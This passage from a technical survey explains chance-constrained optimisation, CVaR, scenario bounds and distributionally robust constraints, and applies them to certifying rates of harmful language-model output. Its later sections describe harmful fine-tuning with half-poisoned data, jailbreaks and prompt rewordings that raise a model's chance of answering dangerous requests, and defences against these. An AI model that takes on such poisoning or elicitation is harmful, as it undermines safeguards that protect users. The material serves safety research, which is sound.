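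$$\min_{\theta}\;c(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{P}_{X\sim P}\big[h(\theta,X)\ge\tau\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $c(\theta)$ is whatever the developer wants to keep low, such as the number of needless refusals, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate. As before, $\tau$ is 0.5.

Two hypothetical assistants show how this differs from a limit on the average:

| | Rude assistant | Erratic assistant |
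|---|---|---|
| Harm scores | 0.03 on every output | 1 on 0.5% of outputs, 0 on the rest |
| Average harm | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 0.5% |
| Average harm at most 0.01? | No | Yes |
| Failure rate at most 0.1%? | Yes | No |

Limiting the average score also limits the failure rate, which by Markov's inequality is at most twice the average when $\tau=0.5$. But to guarantee at most one failure in a million this way, the average would have to be no higher than 0.0000005, and a little rudeness would exceed that. A chance constraint implies very little about the average, since the earlier assistant that scored 0.49 on every prompt satisfies it. The constraint also treats scores of 0.5 and 1 as equally bad.

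### Why the constraint is hard to optimise

The probability in the constraint is the average of an indicator, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A tiny change to a network's weights usually pushes no logged output across the threshold, so the measured failure rate stays the same. Its gradient is then zero, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights.

The set of acceptable decisions is also usually nonconvex. Suppose the developer can adjust two filters, one for requests about malware and one for requests about poisons. Each kind of request makes up 1% of prompts, a filter works only at full strength, and the permitted failure rate is 1%. Running either filter at full strength with the other switched off gives a failure rate of 1%, which satisfies the constraint. Halfway between these two settings, both filters run at half strength, neither works, and the failure rate is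 2%.

Solving a chance-constrained problem generally requires choosing which failures to accept. With 100 logged cases and 5 permitted failures, there are about 75 million ways to choose the five. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard even when every safety condition is a linear inequality.

### The CVaR approximation

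The usual remedy is to replace the indicator with something larger that has a slope. For any $t>0$, the function $\max\{0,\,1+(h-\tau)/t\}$ is at least 1 when $h\ge\tau$ and never negative, so its average is at least the failure rate. The chance constraint therefore holds whenever

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\,1+\frac{h(\theta,X)-\tau}{t}\Big\}\Big]\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for some } t>0 .$$

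With $t=0.1$, a score of 0.4 counts as 0, a score of 0.45 as half a failure and a score of 1 as six failures. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) explain in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that this method amounts to a limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Apart from borderline cases, the average score over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outputs must not exceed $\tau$. This constraint is convex whenever the harm score is a convex function of the decision, so standard software can handle it.

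The CVaR version is also stricter than the chance constraint. Suppose the developer permits a failure rate of 1%, and an assistant scores 1 on 0.6% of outputs and 0 on the rest. The assistant satisfies the chance constraint, but its average over the worst 1% of outputs is 0.6, so the CVaR version rejects it. If those failures scored 0.7 instead, the average would be 0.42 and the assistant would pass. Operations researchers usually see this strictness as a drawback, since it rules out cheaper decisions. A safety team may well prefer it, because a detailed recipe for a nerve agent is worse than an answer that barely counts as a failure.

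A language model's harm score is not a convex function of its weights, so the CVaR version provides useful gradients for fine-tuning but does not guarantee finding the best solution.

### What a failure-free trial can certify

Certifying a finished assistant is simpler, because the developer only has to estimate a failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, then $N$ independent outputs all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

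$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To certify a rate of one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a single failure. The requirement rises if some outputs fail:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
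| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 10.5 million |

An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million will probably not pass, because it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. It would need a true failure rate of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance of passing.

Three million outputs are also too many for people to read, so a classifier has to judge them. If the classifier misses half of all failures, a trial in which it finds none supports a bound of only $6/N$. The developer would need a separate study to measure the classifier's miss rate, and the rarest kinds of failure are the hardest to include in it.

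The rule assumes that the developer chose the assistant before looking at the data. If the developer instead tests 1,000 versions on the same log and releases one that never failed, the bound must account for the possibility that a bad version passed by chance. Splitting the 5% among the 1,000 versions gives a bound of $\ln(20{,}000)/N$, or about $9.9/N$. This is still manageable, but a network's weights can take far more than 1,000 values.

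### The scenario approach

The scenario approach extends this reasoning to decisions with continuously adjustable parts. The developer draws $N$ independent prompts, which the literature calls scenarios, and finds the cheapest decision that meets the requirement on all of them. Let $V(\hat\theta_N)$ be the probability that this decision fails on a new prompt. For convex programs, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that

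$$\mathbb{P}^N\big[V(\hat\theta_N)>\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

where $d$ is the number of decision variables. The theorem assumes that the program has a unique solution, but it needs no knowledge of the distribution. With one variable, the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which gives the rule of three again.

The number of variables $d$ matters because at most $d$ of the sampled constraints in a convex program determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Suppose we draw $N+1$ prompts and solve the program using only the first $N$. The solution can fail on the last prompt only if that prompt is one of the at most $d$ that determine the solution for all $N+1$. Because the prompts are in random order, this happens with probability at most $d/(N+1)$.

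At 95% confidence, the number of samples needed for a failure rate of one in 1,000 is roughly as follows:

| Decision variables | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 15,700 |
| 100 | 117,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 million |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion |

A developer who treats a billion weights as decision variables would need a trillion prompts. With fewer prompts than weights, the sum in the theorem equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The problem is also nonconvex, so removing any one of the $N$ prompts may change the solution. This can happen when a network memorises a safe answer to each logged prompt and learns nothing about other prompts. Researchers have begun to extend the theory to nonconvex problems, in part by solving the problem first and then counting the constraints that affect the solution.

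The approach does suit small decisions about a large model. Suppose a filter scores the risk of each output from a fixed assistant, and the developer has to choose the score above which to block. The developer can pick the loosest threshold that blocks every harmful output in the trial. This is a convex problem with one variable, so with 95% confidence, at most $3/N$ of new outputs will be both harmful and unblocked. The developer can train the model's weights in any way, then apply the rule of three to prompts that weren't used in training.

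All these guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the sample. Hota and colleagues go further because, in practice, samples may be few and may not come from the true distribution.

### Requiring the constraint under every distribution in a set

A distributionally robust chance constraint limits the failure rate under every member of an ambiguity set:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{P}_{X\sim Q}\big[h(\theta,X)\ge\tau\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

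The Cantelli bound of 1.07% was the left-hand side of this constraint for the set of distributions with a fixed mean and standard deviation. Wasserstein and KL balls require different calculations.

Suppose the adversary can choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the log. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance from the logged prompt $x_i$ to the nearest prompt on which the assistant fails, with $\Delta_i = 0$ if it fails on $x_i$ itself. Each logged prompt has probability $1/N$, so turning it into a failure uses $\Delta_i/N$ of the budget $r$. Every such move raises the failure rate by the same amount, $1/N$, so the adversary moves the prompts in order of distance, nearest first, until the budget runs out. The last move may shift only part of a prompt's probability.

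Sort the distances so that $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the smallest. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any positive radius, the constraint holds exactly when

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N}\Delta_{(i)}\;\ge\;r .$$

The left-hand side is how much budget the adversary needs to make a share $\varepsilon$ of the log fail. If this is at least the budget it has, the adversary cannot push the failure rate above $\varepsilon$.

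The dual from the section on Wasserstein distance leads to the same answer. Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, derives it for linear constraints, and Hota and colleagues for a broader class. When the loss is an indicator, the adversary has only two sensible options for a safe prompt. Leaving it alone gains nothing, and moving it to the nearest failure gains $1-\lambda\Delta_i$ at a price of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The worst-case failure rate is therefore

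$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\{0,\,1-\lambda\Delta_i\}\Big\}.$$

Xie then rewrites the constraint as a CVaR condition on the distances. The average distance over the nearest share $\varepsilon$ of prompts must be at least $r/\varepsilon$, which is the inequality above divided by $\varepsilon$.

Suppose every logged prompt lies 0.2 from the nearest harmful one and the radius is 0.01. The earlier bound $r/\Delta$ is exact here and gives a worst-case rate of $0.01/0.2$, or 5%. The dual gives the same value at $\lambda=5$, where the first term is $5\times0.01=0.05$ and every term in the sum is $\max\{0,1-1\}=0$.

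Distances to failure are less even in real logs. Suppose the assistant already fails on 0.1% of the prompts in a log, another 2% are 0.05 from a failure, and the rest are 0.5 away. With the same radius of 0.01, the adversary uses 0.001 to move the 2% into failure and the remaining 0.009 to move another 1.8%. Together with the original 0.1%, this makes the worst-case failure rate 3.9%. Dividing the radius by the average distance, 0.49, gives only about 2%, because the few prompts close to failure barely lower the average.

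Strict targets allow very little shift. If every prompt is a distance of 0.2 from the nearest harmful one and the developer wants a worst-case harm rate of one in 10,000, the radius can be at most 0.00002, which allows only 0.01% of traffic to move that far. This calculation assumes that someone can measure those distances, which is difficult for text.

### How a KL ball inflates the failure rate

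For a KL ball, let $p$ be the failure rate under the nominal distribution and $q$ the rate under a reweighted one. The cheapest way to reach $q$ is to multiply the probability of every failing prompt by $q/p$ and that of every safe prompt by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, because uneven weights within either group only add to the divergence. The worst-case rate is the $q$ above $p$ that uses up the radius:

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=r .$$

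For a nominal rate of one in 10,000 and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case rate is about 2.3%, more than 200 times the nominal one. Substituting $q=0.02255$ into the equation gives 0.1222 for the first term and −0.0222 for the second, which add up to the radius, 0.1000.

A radius of 0.1 is reasonable. The earlier shift from 10% medical prompts to 20% had a KL divergence of 0.044, and a ball just large enough to contain it would still raise the worst-case failure rate from one in 10,000 to about 1.2%. The ball doesn't restrict which prompts become more common, so the worst case must allow for the entire shift going towards the failures. A radius of only about 0.00004 is enough to double the rate from one to two in 10,000.

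The calculation can also be reversed to find the stricter nominal limit equivalent to a worst-case limit over a KL ball. Chen and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong. With a radius of 0.1, a worst-case rate of 1% requires a nominal rate of about one in 6 million, which would take some 18 million failure-free trials to certify. A worst-case rate of one in 10,000 requires a nominal rate of about $2\times10^{-439}$, which no experiment could establish.

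For rare failures, a cap on the probability ratio is easier to satisfy. If no prompt can become more than ten times as likely as before, a failure rate of one in 10,000 can rise to at most one in 1,000. But an attack can far exceed this cap. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, a prompt that one user in a million had tried may become thousands of times more common.

The result also depends on the centre of the ball. Every distribution in a KL ball centred on the log gives unseen prompts zero probability, so if the log contains no failures, the worst-case failure rate is zero at every radius. But Hu and Hong's result holds for any nominal distribution, so the developer can instead centre the ball on the unknown distribution that produced the log and use the rule of three to bound its failure rate. After 10,000 trials without a failure, that rate is at most 0.03% with 95% confidence.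 A KL radius of 0.1 raises the bound to about 2.8%, which covers both sampling error and shift.

### Finding the best decision

The formulas above evaluate a given assistant. To optimise over decisions, Chen and colleagues turn the Wasserstein version into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Their reformulation is exact and has one such variable per data point. It covers a single linear safety condition, or several at once if the uncertainty affects only their limits and not the coefficients of the decision.

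One test of distributionally robust chance constraints used a transport problem in which five factories had to meet uncertain demand at 20 distribution centres with at least 90% probability. With fewer than 800 samples, an ordinary chance constraint produced plans that failed far more often than the allowed 10% on new data. The robust version's failure rate stayed close to 10%, and its plans typically cost less than 2% more. This supports using the method against sampling error, but the test did not involve a shift, because the new data came from the same distribution as the samples.

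The exact method becomes slow as the number of samples grows, so practitioners use approximations. Chen and colleagues examined two, one based on CVaR and one on the Bonferroni inequality. This inequality bounds the probability that at least one condition fails by the sum of the probabilities that each fails. A developer who wants at most 1% of outputs to contain dangerous advice or a privacy leak could use the Bonferroni approach by limiting each to 0.5%.

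Each approximation can fail where the other succeeds. In one example, one condition fails at an acceptably low rate, but by a wide margin when it does. The CVaR version then finds no acceptable decision, while the Bonferroni version reaches the true optimum by giving that condition almost the whole allowance. In another example, both conditions fail on the same cases, slightly less often than the joint limit permits. Any division of the allowance gives at least one condition half or less, which is below its failure rate, so the Bonferroni version finds no solution, while the CVaR version is exact. A follow-up paper, *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), adds the ALSO-X method to the comparison and gives a case in which that method reaches the true optimum.

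The CVaR version is too strict because it in effect lets the adversary move other prompts further when some prompts in the log are already deep in the unsafe region. If the best decision has no failures in the log, the adversary gains no extra movement and the approximation is exact. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the linear problems they study, this always happens when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/N$, so the CVaR version is exact for very strict safety targets.

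By late 2026 there were faster methods for looser targets. In *On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs*, Wang, Jiang and Shen (2026) show that the exact constraint equals the CVaR constraint minus a second convex function, which measures the refund. Their algorithm replaces this second function with a linear approximation at the current decision, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new decision. Every decision along the way satisfies the robust constraint. In an example with five scenarios, the CVaR solution's objective value was about three times the optimum, while the new method found the optimum.

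They also tested it on investment portfolios of 50 assets. With 100 samples and one return target, the new method matched the exact solver's average cost in every setting and took a few hundredths of a second. With 1,000 samples and five targets, the exact solver finished none of the instances within an hour. The new method took 3 to 6 seconds on average and found portfolios that cost no more than the solver's best and up to 40% less than the CVaR ones. It can still stop at a suboptimal decision, and an improved version of ALSO-X beat it in one constructed example.

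These methods require each constraint to be linear in the decision when the uncertain quantities are fixed, and linear in those quantities when the decision is fixed. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Programming with Wasserstein Metric* (Gu and Wang, 2021) relaxes this, but its exact reformulation is nonconvex, and its constraint functions must still be convex in the uncertainty and concave in the decision. A language model's harm score has neither property. Chen and colleagues prove the test based on sorted distances for a fixed decision and an unsafe region of almost any shape, so it does not need them. A developer can therefore apply the test to a finished assistant, given a trustworthy lower bound on each distance. A search for harmful rewrites yields only upper bounds, because it may miss a closer one.

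## Bounding the rate of harmful outputs in language models

The exact methods for chance constraints do not apply to training a language model, so Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, enforce the constraint approximately with gradients. They want to prevent harmful fine-tuning, in which a model learns a new task and starts answering dangerous requests it used to refuse. This can happen even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

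### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

The method needs a reference model with weights $\theta_0$ and a safety set of $n$ prompts, each paired with a safe response. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ is minus the log probability that the model gives to the $i$-th safe response. The degradation $D_i(\theta)=\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta_0)$ is positive if fine-tuning has made that response less likely. The fine-tuned model must satisfy

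$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{D_i(\theta)>b\}\le\varepsilon .$$

In the main tests, $b$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, so the probability of the safe response may fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the safety set. Many other defences limit average degradation, so gains on easy prompts can hide large losses on a few others.

The indicator has no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with the same kind of ramp as in the CVaR approximation:

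$$g(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1+\beta(D_i(\theta)-b)\}-\varepsilon\;\le\;0 .$$

With their slope of $\beta=10$, each term simplifies to $10\max\{0,D_i\}$, and the constraint becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average positive degradation. By Markov's inequality, this limit implies the original constraint, because 0.005/0.1 is 5%. But it again constrains an average, although improvements on some examples can no longer offset losses on others. It allows every example to degrade by 0.005, or 5% of them by 0.1, or one in 1,000 by 5.

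Replacing the ramp with an exponential would turn the constraint into a limit on entropic risk, a rescaled logarithm of the average of $e^{\beta D_i}$. By the identity behind the KL worst case, this would also limit the average degradation under every reweighting of the safety set, though the limit loosens as the KL divergence grows. The main tests used the ramp, which does not have this property.

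### The corrected gradient step

Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss on the new task. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction $-\nabla\mathcal L$. The constrained method takes the closest direction $d$ that satisfies $\nabla g^\top d\le-\kappa g$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This direction has a simple formula:

$$d=-\nabla\mathcal L-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g^\top\nabla\mathcal L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\Big\}.$$

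Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to one over the step size, so the condition requires $g$ to be at most zero after the step, to a first approximation. If the ordinary step already meets the condition, $\lambda$ is zero and the step is unchanged. If the model is exactly at the limit and the ordinary step would raise $g$, the correction removes only the part of the step that would raise it.

The guarantee that the model stays within the limit assumes exact values of $g$ and its gradient. In the tests, both were estimated at each step from a minibatch of ten safety examples. If 10% of the safety set violated the limit, which is twice the allowed rate, about a third of such minibatches would contain no violations. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to $g$ to absorb this noise. Their optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each coordinate of the update, which the derivation doesn't cover. Each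 training step took about twice as long as an ordinary one.

### Tests with half the data poisoned

Entesari and Fazlyab ran their tests on Qwen 3.5 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 prompts with safe responses from BeaverTails, a public dataset, to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half pairing harmful prompts with harmful answers. The ordinary tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Afterwards, each model answered 700 new harmful prompts from BeaverTails. A classifier flagged an answer if it gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4.

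These are the shares of flagged answers, averaged over three runs where fine-tuning was involved:

| Model | Original | Reference | SST-2, undefended | SST-2, constrained | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

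The constraint kept each model close to its reference, as designed. For the 4B model on SST-2, the harm rate rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% as the harmful share of the data increased from 5% to 50%. The results for AG News were within a percentage point of those for SST-2.

The Llama results show the weakness of a relative constraint. Safety training had raised the model's harm rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then preserved the worse model. The same happened to a lesser degree with the 9B model.

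On SST-2 and AG News, the constraint lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points. Two models had larger drops on GSM8K. The 4B model solved 26.7% of the problems with the constraint and 63.3% without it, and Llama solved 26.8% with it and 35.5% without it. The 9B model did slightly better with the constraint, 32.5% against 30.0%, but the results varied by 8 or 9 points between runs. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, the constrained method reached 14.0%, below the reference model's 17.0%.

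Entesari and Fazlyab write that their method "consistently outperforms the baselines", but their tables don't support this. Among the methods in the main comparison, theirs had the lowest harm rate in four of nine combinations of model and task. With the 9B model, SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after fine-tuning, had a lower harm rate than their method on all three tasks. They argue that on GSM8K the methods with less harm had mostly failed to learn the task, and SafeLoRA did solve only 13.5% of the problems with the 4B model. But this doesn't explain the SST-2 result with the 9B model, where SafeLoRA was slightly more accurate as well as less harmful.

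Antibody, a defence that also changes the initial safety training, had lower harm rates than the constrained method in eight of the nine combinations. On Llama with SST-2, the rate was 47.0% for Antibody and 77.6% for the constrained method. Much of this advantage came from a safer starting point, so Entesari and Fazlyab also applied their constraint to Antibody's reference models. On GSM8K, this gave the lowest harm rates of any method they tried. Depending on the task, harm rates still rose from the reference model's 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8% on the 4B model, and from 42.6% to between 54.3% and 64.1% on Llama.

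Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the loss on the safety set doesn't fully capture the extra safety of Antibody's models, and add that they had not retuned the constraint for these models. The loss is a poor proxy because any particular response of a hundred words has a minute probability under any model, so keeping that probability steady leaves nearly all of the model's other possible answers unconstrained. Changing the permitted share $\varepsilon$ did not control the harm rate either. When they varied it from 1% to 20% on the 4B model, the harm rate stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend.

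The constraint therefore does not certify a rate of harmful outputs, even for the prompts in the safety set. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the safety set, so the experiment did not measure how well the constraint protects against other kinds of request. Entesari and Fazlyab propose instead constraining a reward model's scores of the language model's own answers, which would be closer to the chance constraint a developer wants.

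### How often one prompt produces harm

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study this randomness for a fixed prompt $c$. They want to know the probability

$$p(c)=\mathbb P_{Y\sim M(\cdot\mid c)}\big[Y\text{ is harmful}\big],$$

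where $M$ is the model and a separate judge model decides what counts as harmful. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak, and recorded the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer, most likely word each time | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
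| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the questions through these errors alone. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so they use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from an altered copy of the model, $M'$, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration:

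$$\hat p(c)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k \frac{M(y_j\mid c)}{M'(y_j\mid c)}\,\mathbf 1\{y_j\text{ is harmful}\}.$$

Suppose harmful answers have probability 1/10,000 under the model and 1/2 under the copy, and each of them is 5,000 times as likely under the copy. Of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1/10,000. If the 500 answers came from the model itself, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

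The estimate is unbiased as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy. They use a tenth of the questions to choose settings for the copy that keep the variance low. In their tests, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

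An unbiased estimate can still be too low in almost every run. Suppose half of the harmful probability in the example, 1/20,000, comes from a kind of answer that the copy gives only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 500 samples has a 99.5% chance of containing no such answer, and its estimate is then about half the true value. In the remaining runs, a single such answer has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The method therefore estimates the harmful probability but doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound on it. Direct sampling also can't check the smallest estimates, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one prompt on Phi-4.

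### Bounds that hold for one prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that estimates of this kind cannot certify anything. They also study a single fixed prompt, but they give rigorous upper and lower bounds on $p(c)$.

The upper bound comes from sampling $N$ independent answers and applying the Clopper–Pearson interval, which inverts the binomial distribution in the same way as the $3/N$ rule. If none of the answers is harmful, the two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about $3.7/N$.

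If the sample contains no harmful answers, the interval's lower limit is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound by using the exact probability a language model assigns to every answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or parts of words). If a search finds a partial answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, the model begins its answer this way with probability 0.001. If that partial answer is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so $p(c)$ is at least 0.001. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful beginnings found, without counting any continuation twice, gives a lower bound that holds with certainty. A poor choice of branches to search weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, and further searching can only raise it.

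For Llama 3.2 3B on one prompt, the lower bound was $4.3\times10^{-7}$ and the upper bound was 5.2%. For Phi-4 on another prompt, they were $2.3\times10^{-14}$ and 26.4%, about 13 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bounds are loose because each experiment generated only about 1,000 tokens, enough for about a dozen full answers from Phi-4. With 10,000 answers, all harmless, the upper bound would be 0.037%.

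A lower bound can refute a claim of safety but cannot support one. For example, a lower bound of $4.3\times10^{-7}$ disproves a claimed rate of one in a billion. Both bounds also depend on the definition of harm and on the sampling settings. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of the words would have counted too. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4, which makes the model's choices less random, reduced the lower bound for Phi-4 from about $10^{-14}$ to $10^{-34}$. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work.

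### From one prompt to a distribution of prompts

A bound for one prompt may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. The most harmful rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. In a sample of 100 questions, with 100 answers to each version, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original questions and 61% of the worst rewordings.

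A developer can bound the overall rate of harmful outputs for a distribution of prompts by sampling one answer to each of $N$ independent prompts. This covers the randomness in both prompts and answers, so the developer doesn't need per-prompt probabilities. Those probabilities are useful for assessing the risk from users who send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1/10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who sends it 20,000 times has an 86% chance of getting at least one.

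Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest harm probability among the prompts a model will receive. Let $F(t)$ be the share of prompts whose harm probability is at most $t$. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent new prompts has a harm probability above $t$ is $1-F(t)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, then 3,000 new prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded questions and predicted the other 70% well.

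That test was easy because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every question on both sides. The test also involved no distribution shift, and the formula holds only if the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. If no prompt in the sample exceeds $t$, the estimated $F(t)$ is 1, so the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. Forecasting beyond the largest observed value requires assumptions about the tail.

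### Prompt Risk Control

The next step is to calibrate a bound on a sample of prompts and then adjust it for a shift. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) do this in *Prompt Risk Control* to choose a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer adds to every user's message. They score the model's answers under each candidate prompt and keep only the candidates with an acceptable statistical upper bound on risk. The risk can be the mean score, CVaR, a quantile, or a measure of how unequally harm falls across users.

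In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested 20 candidate instructions using 3,500 scored prompts. They required 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. A simple method puts a band of constant width around the observed distribution of scores. Splitting the 5% chance of error among the 20 candidates gives a band of about 2.9 points, so an instruction would pass if at least 95.4% of its sampled answers scored 0.05 or less. Zollo and colleagues instead used a band that is tighter in the tail. On new data, the instruction with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful instruction that had passed the test stayed within it.

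This guarantee assumes that the scored prompts come from the deployment distribution. Zollo and colleagues relax that assumption for covariate shift, but they need a sample of deployment prompts, which need not be scored. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart and use it to estimate each prompt's importance weight, which is its probability density in deployment divided by its density in the trial. They then keep each scored prompt with a probability proportional to its weight and calculate the bound from those that remain.

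In the earlier shift from 10% medical prompts to 20%, the weights are 2 for medical prompts and 8/9 for cooking prompts. From 10,000 scored prompts, the method keeps all 1,000 medical ones and about 4,000 of the 9,000 cooking ones, which gives the right mix but leaves only half the data. If some prompts became 100 times as common, only about 1% of the data would remain. Because the weights are estimates, the method also computes confidence intervals for them and loosens the final bound accordingly.

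Zollo and colleagues tested this on a shift from ordinary conversations to red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful answers. They had 40,000 scored prompts and 38,961 unscored ones, and bounded the median toxicity of the model's answers:

| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound adjusted for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Actual value on red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

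The adjusted bound held, but it was about 19 times the actual value. The other bound failed by only 0.00005. More importantly, a bound on the median allows almost half of the answers to be as toxic as possible, so it protects only weakly against red-team prompts.

The developer doesn't have to guess a radius for this method, because the sample from deployment shows how the prompts have shifted. But that sample must be representative of future prompts, and the harm from a given prompt must not have changed. The deployment prompts must also resemble ones in the trial, since a kind of prompt with zero density in the trial has an infinite weight. The confidence intervals for the weights depend on the trial and deployment densities varying smoothly. Zollo and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could offer a non-trivial bound for an arbitrary shift without data.

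A developer who has the deployment prompts can often avoid the procedure by running the assistant on them and scoring the answers. The adjustment is worthwhile mainly when scoring requires doctors or other expensive judges. In the red-team test, an automatic classifier scored the answers, so Zollo and colleagues could measure the actual value directly.

### Putting the ambiguity set on scores

Conformal prediction also calibrates on held-out data. It usually gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, but the same calculation can give a developer a threshold that a new harm score will stay below with, say, 90% probability. With 999 scores in the log, the threshold is the 900th smallest. The developer doesn't need to know the distribution of scores, but the new score must come from the same distribution as the others. The 90% is an average over possible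 logs, whereas Prompt Risk Control gives a bound that holds for most individual logs.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, extend the method to an ambiguity set with two size parameters. A distribution $Q$ belongs to the set if some transport plan turns the nominal distribution $P$ into $Q$ while moving at most a share $\rho$ of the probability further than a distance $r$:

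$$\mathcal U_{r,\rho}=\Big\{Q:\;\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\pi\big(d(Z,Z')>r\big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

Most inputs can therefore change slightly, and a few can change completely. With $\rho=0$ this is the type-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball, and with $r=0$ it is the total variation ball.

If $Z$ is the harm score itself, the worst case is easy to work out. After the shift, a score can reach 0.5 only if it was at least $0.5-r$ before or if it belongs to the share $\rho$ that can go anywhere. The failure rate is therefore at most

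$$P(Z\ge 0.5-r)+\rho .$$

Suppose 0.1% of scores are at least 0.5 and 0.4% are at least 0.45. With $r=0.05$ and $\rho=1\%$, the worst-case failure rate is 0.4% + 1% = 1.4%. The same reasoning gives a conformal threshold for 90% coverage equal to the 91% quantile plus 0.05. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies these two corrections to safe planning.

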